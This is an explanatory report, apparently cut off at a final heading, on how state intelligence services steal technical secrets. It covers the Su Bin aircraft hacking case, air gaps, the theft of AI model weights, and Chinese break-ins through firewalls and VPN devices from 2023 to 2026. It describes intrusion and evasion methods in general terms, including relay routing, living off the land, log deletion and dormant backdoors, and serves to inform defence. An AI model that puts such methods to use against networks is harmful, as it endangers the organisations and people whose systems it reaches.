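# Remote hacking, close access and human sources: how state intelligence services obtain protected technical secrets

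## The four ways a state service reaches a protected secret

Technical espionage is the covert collection, by or for a government, of designs, source code, test results and other know-how that the owner keeps secret. Civilian and military intelligence services both do it, and they target companies and laboratories as well as ministries and armies. For most of the twentieth century, they relied on people who photographed documents or hid microphones. Much of the work is now done through computer networks. Michael Warner, in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence* (2017), judged that espionage changed little when it moved to networks, and that the main difference is scale.

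Keeping the only copy of a secret on a computer with no outside connection blocks the usual route for a hacker in another country. It does much less against a recruited employee. Against a device hidden nearby, or equipment altered before delivery, its effectiveness depends largely on how the spies plan to get the stolen data out.

### The routes

Remote intrusion means breaking into a computer system over a network, with no one from the service near the target. According to the Department of Justice, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted in a plea agreement to conspiring with two people in China from 2008 to 2014 to break into American networks, including Boeing computers in California.

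Close access is collection that needs a person or device in or near the target's premises. The Department of Justice alleged in *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* that in April 2018 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked a rental car with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in its boot beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

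A human source is a person with access to secrets who passes them to an intelligence service. Services call this person an agent and the employee who recruits and handles agents a case officer, though newspapers often call both "agents". *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on CIA operational files to describe Adolf Tolkachev, who gave the agency Soviet military research for more than seven years. "Insider" is a broader term for anyone with authorised access to the target, whether a service recruited, planted or deceived them, or they acted alone. The *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024*, from the US government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center, includes people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so a technician who plugs in a stranger's memory stick is an insider without being anyone's agent.

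Supply-chain interdiction means intercepting equipment between maker and buyer, altering it and sending it on. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the internal newsletter of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers, installed hidden beacons that would later contact the agency, and repacked the goods for delivery. A service can also exploit trust in a supplier by slipping malicious code into a software update or by asking a manufacturer to weaken its own products. The definition excludes both methods because neither requires intercepting equipment in transit.

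### Why real operations mix them

Few services rely on a single route. In its *National Counterintelligence Strategy of the United States of America 2020-2022*, published in 2020, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes foreign services combining traditional spying with supply-chain and cyber operations, and singles out supply-chain tampering coordinated with network intrusions and insiders. The usual term for a state-grade hacking group is "advanced persistent threat". *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, defines this as an adversary that uses cyber, physical and deceptive means, and keeps trying over a long period while adapting to the defenders.

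The GRU indictment gives the clearest reason for combining methods. When remote hacking failed to capture passwords, or the captured accounts lacked the privileges to open the wanted material, technical officers travelled to where the victims were. They broke in over Wi-Fi, including hotel Wi-Fi, and handed the access to colleagues in Russia. Other factors, including cost and the risk of arrest, also affect the choice of method.

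American documents show a similar arrangement in how the agencies are organised. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) published a 2012 classification guide to TAREX, an NSA programme that ran both close-access and human-source operations. Its remit also covered supply-chain work and hardware implants. Although the NSA is best known for remote interception, it had its own field staff, who according to the guide worked within operations of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

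A single case can belong under two routes. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an engineer at the AI company OpenAI over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors have since alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family, CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If the allegations hold, the case involved both an insider and a close-access device.

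### The stages of a theft

A state service steals technical secrets in five stages. It chooses a target, gains initial access, finds the material it wants, moves it out of the owner's control (exfiltration), and works out what it has taken.

Su Bin's case shows all five, with different people doing different parts. Su emailed the others to say which people, companies and technologies to target, according to Stars and Stripes' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty in cyberspying case* (2016). One of them then broke in and sent back directory listings, which give the names of files and folders but not their contents. Su picked the ones worth stealing and translated the data after it was stolen. The group also wrote reports for a department of the Chinese military's General Staff headquarters, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*.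 Knowing which of many thousands of aircraft files mattered took a different skill from breaking in, and Su didn't need to access Boeing's network himself to use it.

A service can use a different route for each stage of an operation. At an anti-doping conference in Lausanne in September 2016, two GRU officers compromised a hotel's Wi-Fi network and, through it, the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official. Others then used the stolen credentials to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada over the internet. The operation thus began with close access and continued with remote intrusion. The NSA combined the same two routes when it intercepted parcels to plant beacons and did everything afterwards over a network. In one case the beacon made contact only after several months, and the agency then used it to survey the surrounding network.

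A human source can help at any of the stages without stealing anything. An employee might only tell a service which project is worth attention, or explain a document that hackers already have. Britain's counter-eavesdropping authority, writing in FCDO Services' *Has modern technology killed HUMINT?*, describes "facilitation agents" who, sometimes unknowingly, let someone else into a sensitive area to install a device.

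### What an air gap blocks

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. According to CISA's glossary, people may still move data across the gap by hand. Most isolated computers need new data, software updates and spare parts to do their work, and somebody has to carry the results out. Each delivery could bring in malicious code. The best-known example is the malware that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

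An air gap affects some stages of an operation much more than others. It doesn't affect the choice of target, because a service can learn who works on what from publications, conference programmes and the ordinary office email that stays online. It hinders first access most. A remote intruder has no path to the machine, and has to find a person or device to carry the code in or give up on that route. Wi-Fi equipment in a car doesn't help either if the protected system has no wireless link, although a device wired into the machine would.

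An air gap also makes the material harder to find. Su's partners could send a listing, wait for an answer and go back for the chosen files. Code that has crossed an air gap cannot receive such instructions, so its developers must decide in advance what it will take, or someone inside must choose the files.

Exfiltration is the other stage that an air gap blocks directly. The NSA's beacon was useful because it could call back, which the same implant could not have done behind a true air gap. The data would have had to leave on a storage device, by a hidden radio transmitter or in someone's memory. Researchers and intelligence services also know of subtler leaks. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal an AI model, including digital access to air-gapped networks and "side-channel" attacks, which recover information from a machine's physical by-products, such as its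 electromagnetic emissions. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are, so their inclusion in the list is little guide to how often they work.

The last stage, understanding, happens in the service's own offices, where the target's air gap cannot prevent it. An air gap also protects only the copy behind it. RAND lists less secure duplicates of sensitive data as a separate attack route, and some secrets are never on the isolated machine. For example, disconnecting a computer elsewhere would not have stopped the recorder in OpenAI's conference room from capturing what executives said there.

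### Training clusters and model weights

Advanced AI models make the question urgent now. A developer trains such a model on a training cluster, a large group of linked computers with specialised chips, which process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. The finished numbers are the model weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. Running the model still takes computing power, which is cheap by comparison, and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The understanding stage is therefore short for a stolen model, though it can take years for the drawings of a jet engine.

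The size of a model's weights helps the defender. RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. Size is less of a protection against someone in the building, because a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

Isolating the cluster has two limits. First, developers sell access to their models over the internet, so a commercial model's weights normally end up on connected computers as well, which RAND treats as a serious constraint on isolation. Second, the methods behind the model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can pass in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. An air gap around the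 cluster therefore protects these methods far less well than it protects weights during training.

### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow range from Soviet institutes to telephone companies, and the same four questions apply to each. How did the service gain access? What did it take, and how much? How did the operation become known? Would an air gap have stopped it?

The fourth question is whether the operation, as the service actually ran it, would have failed if the secret had been on a computer with no outside connection. Some victims could never have worked that way, because a telephone network is useless if it connects to nothing. A yes means only that this operation would have failed. The service may still try another route, as the GRU did when it sent out teams because remote hacking had fallen short.

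The third question affects how far to trust the whole collection. Almost every case in the public record is known because somebody caught the operation or leaked the documents, which skews any count of the routes services prefer. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote in 2024 that many Chinese, Russian and Iranian intelligence activities "still go undetected". Warner compares a hidden implant to a spy, because failing to find one may mean either that there was none or that investigators looked in the wrong place.

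The evidence for the known cases also varies in strength. Su Bin pleaded guilty. The charges against the GRU officers are accusations, though the Dutch service recovered equipment from the car containing data that matched the Lausanne hotel's Wi-Fi network. Public knowledge of the NSA's parcels comes from the agency's own newsletter, whose author had reason to present the work as a success.

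## The C-17 and F-35 thefts: military hackers guided by a businessman

Su Bin's company, Lode-Tech, had a handful of employees and specialised in aircraft cable harnesses, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. Su had trained in aviation, had Canadian residency and travelled to North America on business. His two partners stayed in China and did the hacking. American prosecutors described them as officers of the Chinese air force, but never named or charged them. Between 2008 and 2014 the three men sought data on Boeing's C-17, a large military transport plane, and two stealth fighters built by Lockheed Martin, the F-22 and the F-35. They also sought data on a weapons programme identified in the court papers only as "Project A".

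*The Shadow War* (Sciutto, 2019) describes how Su cultivated contacts inside much larger American and Canadian contractors. Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told Sciutto that Su would play down what he wanted by asking for a single system that he might sell to a client, rather than for a whole aircraft. Each aircraft has dozens of smaller suppliers, so such requests sounded like ordinary business. However, the facts Su later admitted do not include any contact giving him a password or a file.

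### From target list to translated file

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* uses the men's e-mails to date the steps of the operation. On 14 December 2009 Su sent one of the hackers a message headed "Target", with the names and positions of American executives, a website and a telephone number. Three days later he sent e-mail addresses and the names of four people connected with a European company. An attacker needs details like these for phishing, which means sending a message that seems to come from a trusted sender so that the recipient opens a harmful attachment or gives away a password. Su's admissions do not cover how the hackers got in.

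The hackers were inside Boeing's network by January 2010. *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors* (Paganini, 2014) quotes, from the criminal complaint, a report in which they counted 18 domains (separately administered parts of the network) and 10,000 computers. They wrote that finding the C-17 material took "painstaking labor and slow groping", and that they kept moving around the network to make their searches harder to notice. They also called it a "secret network", though the FBI had no proof that the stolen data was classified.

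On 21 January one of the hackers turned to Su again, sending him an archive of directory listings and asking which files were important and what they were. Two of the listings ran to 321 and 1,381 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Within a week Su returned a 1,467-page document with 146 files and folders highlighted, which spared the hackers from downloading and opening unwanted files. At least 19 of the highlighted files had "test" or "testing" in their names.

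The hackers sent the stolen data through relay servers, which are computers in other countries that hide where a connection begins and ends. Their report claimed that the routes crossed at least three countries, one of them chosen because it was not on friendly terms with the United States. According to complaint passages quoted in *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network* (Lemos, 2014), the chain ended in Hong Kong or Macau, and someone then collected the data in person and carried it into mainland China. Using a courier left investigators no network connection to follow across the border.

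By early February 2010, Su had also shown some of the C-17 files to experts in China, and he told the hackers that nobody there had seen such material before. He assigned monetary values to categories of documents, and in 2012 he translated part of an F-35 test plan into Chinese. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* identifies the addressee of the group's reports as the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, which handled military intelligence.

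Su's lawyers argued at sentencing that he played a minor part, because the officers could have managed without him. Prosecutors answered that the hacker could break in but would not have known whom to target, what to take or how to explain it. The prosecutors had an interest in making Su's role look large, and the Chinese military could presumably have found another aerospace engineer, but the e-mails support the prosecutors' account of what he did. Su contributed expertise rather than access, unlike the usual recruited insider.

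### The hackers' own figures

Almost every number in the case comes from the thieves. Sciutto reports their claim to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 alone, 65 gigabytes in all. The Air Force investigators repeat the 630,000 as fact, but in the sentencing papers, prosecutors cite one hacker's claim that 85,000 C-17 files were stolen. The length of the spying is also uncertain. Paganini describes a year of spying on Boeing before the group moved on to other contractors, while AIN's *Two-Year Legal Saga Of Chinese Cyber Hack Of U.S. Military Aircraft* (2016) describes the 65 gigabytes as taken over two years from dozens of military projects.

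The reported costs were small. Paganini reports that the group received about $1 million for a team and infrastructure outside China, and Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35 Stealth Jet Secrets* puts the cost of the operation at more than $500,000. The two figures may describe different budgets. They are not audited totals, and they would not include the officers' salaries or the work of the people in China who had to make use of the files.

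The totals may well be inflated. Noel Neeman, the FBI agent who swore the complaint, warned that the hackers might have exaggerated their success. In a November 2011 report, they asked for support to finish acquiring the data on Project A, so they stood to gain from an impressive record. The evidence for the break-in itself is stronger. Neeman wrote, in a passage quoted by The Register (2014), that a long C-17 file listing in the men's e-mails matched the files and folders on Boeing's systems in extensive detail.

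In court, the government valued only seven of the stolen C-17 technical orders, the manuals for operating and maintaining the aircraft. An Air Force colonel estimated that they had cost about $1.9 million to produce, or at least $1.5 million using 2010 figures. A defence expert who had not seen the manuals estimated $742,000. Both estimates cover the labour of writing the seven manuals and do not measure what China gained from them.

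### What is on record about the F-35

Su's case involved less F-35 material than its reputation suggests. The main item was the flight test plan, which took Lockheed Martin nearly 60,000 hours of work and whose original version dated from 2001. It set out how many aircraft the company would build for testing, how many hours they would fly, which components it would test and with what instruments. The plan was valuable, but nobody could build an F-35 from it. One of the hackers also photographed a screen showing a training presentation on the F-22 launcher that pushes missiles out of the aircraft's internal bay. The engineer who wrote the presentation told the court that a reader could reverse-engineer much of the launcher from it.

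The evidence for a much larger theft comes from outside the case. In 2015 the press published an NSA document that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the agency. According to the Washington Free Beacon's summary, the NSA believed that China had taken more than 50 terabytes of data from American defence and government networks, including the number and types of modules in the F-35's radar and detailed schematics of its engine. Fifty terabytes is more than 750 times what Su's partners claimed to have taken on the C-17.

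The document has weaknesses as evidence because it is an agency's internal summary, no court has tested it, and it does not attribute the F-35 data to Su's group. Other groups were certainly active. The Belfer Center's *Confronting China's Efforts to Steal Defense Information* links F-35 designs to Unit 61398, a Chinese military hacking unit in Shanghai that the security company Mandiant exposed in 2013. It is reasonable to accept that China obtained important F-35 data, but this does not establish how much of it reached Chinese aircraft designers, or when.

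### Similar-looking aircraft

China has since flown three aircraft that invite comparison with American ones: the Y-20 transport (C-17), the J-20 fighter (F-22) and the smaller J-31 fighter (F-35). The Belfer Center paper calls the J-20 an apparent "carbon-copy" of the F-22 and states that China built both the J-20 and the J-31 with information Su had procured.

The dates make it hard to believe that Su's material shaped the J-20's basic design, which must have been settled long before the aircraft first flew in January 2011. The hacker had photographed the F-22 launcher presentation only nine months earlier. The J-20 also has small forward wings that the F-22 lacks. The J-31 first flew in October 2012, five months after Su e-mailed his translation of the F-35 test plan. Earlier thefts by other groups could have informed either design, and Su's material could have helped with later changes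 or testing. Boeing's data could more plausibly have influenced the Y-20, because the hackers had been reading C-17 files for up to three years when it first flew in January 2013.

A Chinese aircraft's resemblance to an American one is weak evidence that its designers used stolen files. Designers who want a low radar signature, or a hold wide enough for a tank to drive into, face the same physics and tend towards similar shapes, and anyone can photograph an aircraft at an air show. Better evidence would be a part, a tolerance or a mistake that appears in both the stolen file and the Chinese aircraft. The court papers in Su's case do not show such a match.

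### Does a stolen design carry the skill to build it?

In 2011 Su's group wrote that their material would let China "rapidly catch up with US levels". Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) that theft no longer lets a country catch up so quickly. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that a small change in one can cause trouble elsewhere. Engineers learn to deal with this through years of design, failure and testing, and much of what they learn stays in the habits of teams and production lines and is never written down. A thief who has the drawings but lacks that experience can't build a weapon that performs as well.

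The article compares China's effort to match the F-22 with Germany's effort to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. Germany built its battleships quickly, largely with industrial skills it already had. China's task was far harder, although its engineers could draw on espionage and a global market in components. The article argues that weapons have become more complex faster than information about them has become easier to steal.

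Engines are the best evidence for this argument. The Y-20 entered service with Russian engines, and early J-20s also flew with them, so having American aircraft data had not fixed China's oldest weakness. China's civilian intelligence service was meanwhile targeting the makers of airliner engines. American military officials told Sciutto, often with some derision, that the Y-20 and J-31 were at best poor copies. The Belfer Center paper reports flaws in the J-20's design and stealth coating, and a belief that China was struggling to make the stolen F-35 information work together.

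The Air Force investigators put the benefit higher, concluding that the C-17 files together let China reverse-engineer many components and save much time and money in research and testing. Anderson, who had seen the intelligence, told Sciutto that the loss of F-35 data was "a huge problem". Neither judgement directly contradicts Gilli and Gilli, because a country can copy hundreds of brackets, pumps and maintenance procedures and still fail to match the whole aircraft. But both judgements come from people who investigated such thefts for a living, and neither is supported by a Chinese programme's schedule showing how many years it saved.

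The stolen test plan also complicates Gilli and Gilli's argument about unwritten knowledge, because it records how experienced engineers work. The Lockheed Martin engineer responsible for the plan told the court that it reflected the company's overall approach to testing. Prosecutors argued that such approaches to solving problems can themselves be trade secrets. Su highlighted 19 test files, which suggests that he also saw value in learning how Boeing had tested its aircraft. Chinese engineers would still need to do their own tests, but these documents could show them which ones to do.

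Later developments have also weakened the more comforting reading of the article. Later J-20s have Chinese engines, and the J-35A, a developed version of the J-31, appeared in public in 2024. The case suggests that stolen designs did not produce equal aircraft within a few years, but they probably helped a country that was building up the necessary skills anyway.

### Detection, and what isolation would have changed

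Sciutto writes that the group had free access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion, and that FBI analysts then traced it through the relay servers to Su. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the court papers did not disclose what first exposed the operation. Prosecutors also told a court that the case might be related to that of a Boeing engineer arrested by police in August 2014, but they gave no details of a link, and the charges against the engineer did not concern espionage. It is therefore possible that an insider helped the hackers, but no public evidence shows this.

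The relays and the courier protected the hackers, officers who were out of reach in China, better than they protected Su. His e-mails supplied much of the evidence, and he lived part of the time in Canada, where police arrested him at America's request in the summer of 2014. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 and was sentenced that July to 46 months in prison. His lawyers had proposed 30 months and the government had wanted 57.

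An air gap around Boeing's C-17 servers would have stopped the operation as the group ran it, because the hackers did all their searching and copying over a live connection. The amount of data gave the defenders little help, because the claimed 65 gigabytes would take less than an hour and a half to copy at 100 megabits a second.

Isolation would have been awkward to maintain, however, because factories and suppliers have to use the detailed files on the servers to make the aircraft's parts. Several partner companies also held F-22 and F-35 data on their computers, so no single contractor could have protected all of it with an air gap. For some files, the FBI could not establish whose computers they had been stolen from. According to the Air Force investigators, much of the stolen C-17 data was not classified, sensitive or subject to export controls. A rule that isolated only the most secret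 documents would have left those files online, and the investigators thought their accumulation had helped China most.

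## Chinese break-ins through firewalls and VPN devices, 2023 to 2025

Su Bin supplied his partners with names and e-mail addresses suited to phishing. By the early 2020s Chinese groups were relying more on breaking into edge devices, which didn't require anyone to open an attachment. Edge devices are the firewalls, mail filters, routers and VPN gateways that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. A VPN, or virtual private network, gives staff an encrypted connection to the office from elsewhere. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes phishing as the old front door for state-sponsored hackers and edge devices as an increasingly important new one.

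### What makes these devices attractive

Edge devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways have to accept traffic from the internet, so a hacker anywhere in the world who knows of a flaw in one can try to exploit it directly. A hacker who gets in can immediately capture passwords, because staff type theirs into the VPN gateway and administrators log in to the firewall itself. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports that some spies used a device's own traffic-recording function to capture passwords and other data passing through it, and never needed to go deeper into the network.

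Companies usually protect laptops and servers with endpoint detection software, which records what programs do and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Most edge devices can't run it. They also have little storage, so investigators have few traces to examine afterwards. *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*, from the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, gives the direct internet connection and the lack of detection software as the main reasons attackers favour these devices.

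Owners are also slow to install security updates, partly because restarting a firewall interrupts everyone behind it. A 2025 study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telephone company, found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the edge-device flaws it tracked, SecurityWeek reported. Prompt updating would not have been enough, because several of the groups used zero-days, flaws that hackers exploit before the manufacturer has issued a fix. According to Kutscher, the first attack came on average seven days before the fix.

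### Barracuda and Fortinet

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is a device that screens incoming mail for spam and viruses. According to Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, a group that Mandiant labels UNC4841 began attacking it on or before 10 October 2022. The hackers sent emails with attachments that exploited a flaw in how the gateway scanned them. The exploit ran during the scan, so nobody had to open the message. The text looked like clumsy spam, with poor grammar and sometimes unfilled placeholders. The investigators suspect that the hackers did this deliberately so that an analyst who came across a message would be unlikely to look closer.

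On 18 May 2023, more than seven months after the first attacks, Barracuda learned of odd traffic from some of its gateways. It found signs of compromise on about 5 per cent of its active gateways worldwide, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Linked to Novel Chinese APT*. Fortune (2023) reported that the victims included hundreds of organisations, nearly a third of them government agencies, including foreign ministries.

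UNC4841 tried to keep its access when Barracuda began sending out fixes on 21 May. The hackers rewrote parts of their malware almost immediately, and over the next three days they worked at high speed against victims in at least 16 countries. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*, they had expected a clean-up and had planted backdoors, or hidden ways back in, on selected targets to survive it. In June Barracuda told affected customers to replace the hardware.

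In 2023 the Dutch discovered malware on a network in their defence ministry. The network had fewer than 50 users and served research projects with two outside institutes, according to Techzine's *How Chinese cyber spies targeted the Dutch Ministry of Defense*. The hackers had come in through a FortiGate, a firewall made by the American company Fortinet. The Dutch intelligence services named the malware COATHANGER and attributed it to China, without naming a group. Installing Fortinet's update did not remove the malware.

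After publishing these findings in February 2024, the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, kept investigating and uncovered a much larger campaign by the same hackers, who had entered at least 20,000 FortiGates within a few months in 2022 and 2023. The hackers had known about the flaw for at least two months before Fortinet disclosed it, and had already entered 14,000 of the devices by then. Their targets included dozens of Western governments and diplomatic institutions, and many defence companies.

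The figure of 20,000 is the number of firewalls the hackers entered, not the number of thefts. They broke into the devices first and later installed persistent malware on those whose owners interested them. The Dutch NCSC thought they could have gone on to steal data or take other action against hundreds of victims, but nobody knows the real number. Su Bin's operation, by contrast, began with the choice of target.

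### Ivanti and Cisco

Ivanti, an American software company, disclosed two flaws in its VPN gateways on 10 January 2024. The security company Volexity had detected an intrusion in the second week of December 2023, about a week after the first known attack. Within days of the disclosure, it counted more than 2,000 compromised gateways. Much of the activity was automated, and Mandiant saw the hackers go beyond this in a smaller set of cases. Mandiant attributed the early attacks to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group.

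The hackers went further at some organisations, including MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Around the start of 2024, they used an Ivanti gateway to enter its network for collaborative research and prototypes. They got past the two-step login by taking over sessions that staff had already opened. MITRE discovered them in April 2024.

Two related campaigns targeted Cisco's ASA firewalls. A customer alerted Cisco to suspicious activity in January 2024, and that April the company disclosed attacks on government networks in several countries. The oldest attack servers it found dated from November 2023, and it could not establish how the hackers had first got in. Government agencies called Cisco in again in May 2025, and in September it disclosed new flaws and attributed the new attacks to the same group. On some older models, the group had altered the code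 that starts the device so that its access survived restarts and updates. CISA gave federal bodies about a day to check their firewalls. Neither Cisco nor CISA published a count of victims. Cisco called the group state-sponsored but named no country. Outside researchers have pointed to China, but the attribution is weaker than for the Barracuda or Fortinet attacks.

### F5 and BRICKSTORM

In October 2025 the Seattle company F5 disclosed that state hackers had held long-term access to its own systems and had taken some of the source code for its BIG-IP products, along with information about flaws it had not yet fixed. BIG-IP products direct and protect traffic to large organisations' websites and applications. F5's customers include 85 per cent of the Fortune 500. Unit 42's *Threat Brief*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP devices exposed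 to the internet.

People briefed by F5 told Bloomberg that the hackers had entered in late 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2025). They got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet, contrary to the advice F5 gives its customers. After moving to F5's virtual machines (complete computers simulated in software), they did almost nothing for over a year. Many companies delete their logs after about that long to save on storage, which erases the record of a break-in. F5 found the intruders on 9 August 2025.

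This material is itself a technical secret, and a spy service can use it to obtain others. Source code makes it easier to look for new flaws in a product, and a service with a list of unfixed flaws doesn't need to search for them. F5 said it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws and had no evidence that the intruders had changed its code.

People familiar with the case said the hackers had used malware called BRICKSTORM. Mandiant had been responding since March 2025 to intrusions at American technology companies, law firms and business-service providers, and had described the malware three weeks before F5's announcement. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related groups but gives no total for the victims. These hackers had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average, and in many cases the logs that might have shown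 how they got in no longer existed.

### From the device to the secrets

A firewall rarely holds the blueprints or source code that a spy service wants. In the BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers used malware on the device as a base and probably also to capture administrators' passwords. They used valid passwords to log in to vCenter, the program administrators use to manage VMware virtual machines. From there they could copy a server that stored the organisation's user accounts. They never switched the copy on, so the security software installed on it never ran. Yoder and colleagues reproduce a log in which an intruder copied such a server and deleted the copy within half an hour.

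The hackers used each set of passwords to get more, until they could sign in to internal code repositories through the ordinary web page and download whole projects. They also read the e-mail of selected developers and system administrators, whose messages help an intruder navigate the network, and of others who worked on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China. Monitoring systems flag very little of this as hacking, because the intruders use real accounts and the organisation's own tools, a practice security specialists call "living off the land".

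Su Bin's partners had hidden their location by relaying their data through servers in several countries. The newer groups hijack large numbers of home and small-office routers and pass their traffic through them, so a login from China may appear to come from a household near the victim. The BRICKSTORM hackers used commercial VPN services, and Yoder and colleagues found signs that they also had a relay network of this type. Blocking known addresses achieves little because the addresses change all the time.

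The BRICKSTORM hackers also monitored the people investigating them. At one organisation that had already begun its investigation, they installed a copy of the malware set to stay inactive until a date months away. The Hacker News (2026) describes a case in which they had been inside the victim's network for at least 18 months before the victim removed them. They then returned through the firewall using an administrator's stolen password. Investigators later found that the group had also compromised the firewall of the outside company that managed the victim's computers.

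### Volt Typhoon, a contrast

The same techniques can also be used to prepare for disrupting essential services. A Chinese group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon entered American power, water, transport and communications networks, often through edge devices, and then worked almost entirely with tools already on those networks. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, and that it had been inside some of the networks for at least five years. American officials think a conflict over Taiwan is the most likely trigger, according to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*.

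The agencies inferred this aim mainly from Volt Typhoon's choice of victims and what the group did once inside. A small water utility has few secrets that would justify keeping access for five years, and the hackers looked for ways to reach the controls of physical equipment. The inference seems sound, so Volt Typhoon belongs in a count of Chinese access through edge devices but not in a count of stolen technology. However, a defender who has just found an intruder on a firewall may be unable to tell whether the intruder is there to steal secrets or to prepare to disrupt equipment.

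### How common, and how long unnoticed

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, found that 31 per cent of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Until then, stolen passwords had always been the most common starting point in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Kutscher's figure for exploitation in Mandiant's own cases is 32 per cent. Organisations also took longer to fix flaws over the period, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

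These percentages cover all kinds of software and attackers, and most of the attackers are criminals. The 2025 edition counted edge devices and VPNs separately. They made up 22 per cent of the targets in cases of exploitation, up from 3 per cent the year before. Exploitation then accounted for a fifth of breaches, so edge devices and VPNs were the way in for about 4 per cent of all breaches, a small share despite the increase. The claim that state spies prefer this route relies on reports about them from intelligence services and incident responders.

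In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time before discovery was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days across all cases. The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. BRICKSTORM's 393 days isn't strictly comparable with these medians, because it is an average for one set of cases and a few very long intrusions could have raised it. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, which is shorter than both the espionage median and the BRICKSTORM average. All these figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found, and the MIVD estimates that only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests is ever discovered.

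### The campaigns continue in 2026

The MIVD's latest annual report, which The Record summarised, describes teams within a Chinese military unit competing in 2025 to find flaws in one type of edge device. The service concluded that China had probably caught up with the United States in offensive hacking, and it expected more campaigns against routers, firewalls and VPN products in 2026.

Attacks in the autumn of 2026 confirmed this. In September Chinese hackers took sensitive information from nearly 1,000 ZyXEL network switches, according to *Recent ZyXEL Switch Vulnerability Exploited by Chinese Hackers* (Arghire, 2026). In October *Chinese APT Exploited BeyondTrust Vulnerability as Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a group named Armory Castle had been exploiting a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access products, since August, deleting logs as it went. Later that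 month hackers combined two flaws to take full control of firewalls, and their victims included a body affiliated to the US government, according to *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026). On 19 November *Newly Patched VMware vCenter Flaw Exploited as Zero-Day by Chinese APT* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that, before a fix existed, a Chinese espionage group had bypassed the login of vCenter, the program that had been so useful to the BRICKSTORM hackers.

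American authorities have targeted the networks and tools that support Chinese hacking. In August the FBI disrupted a relay network that hackers had used to profile and steal from American organisations (The Hacker News, *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations*, 2026). In October the United States seized MicroScan and FishHub, two hacking tools that several Chinese groups had shared (Arghire, *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools*, 2026).

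The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), published by ten agencies from seven countries, is an advisory about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that equips state-linked hackers. Its opening summary lists eight flaws, all catalogued between 2014 and 2023, including one in a VPN product that Ivanti later bought. Chinese hackers evidently don't use a zero-day when an old, unpatched flaw is enough.

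### China's denials and counter-accusations

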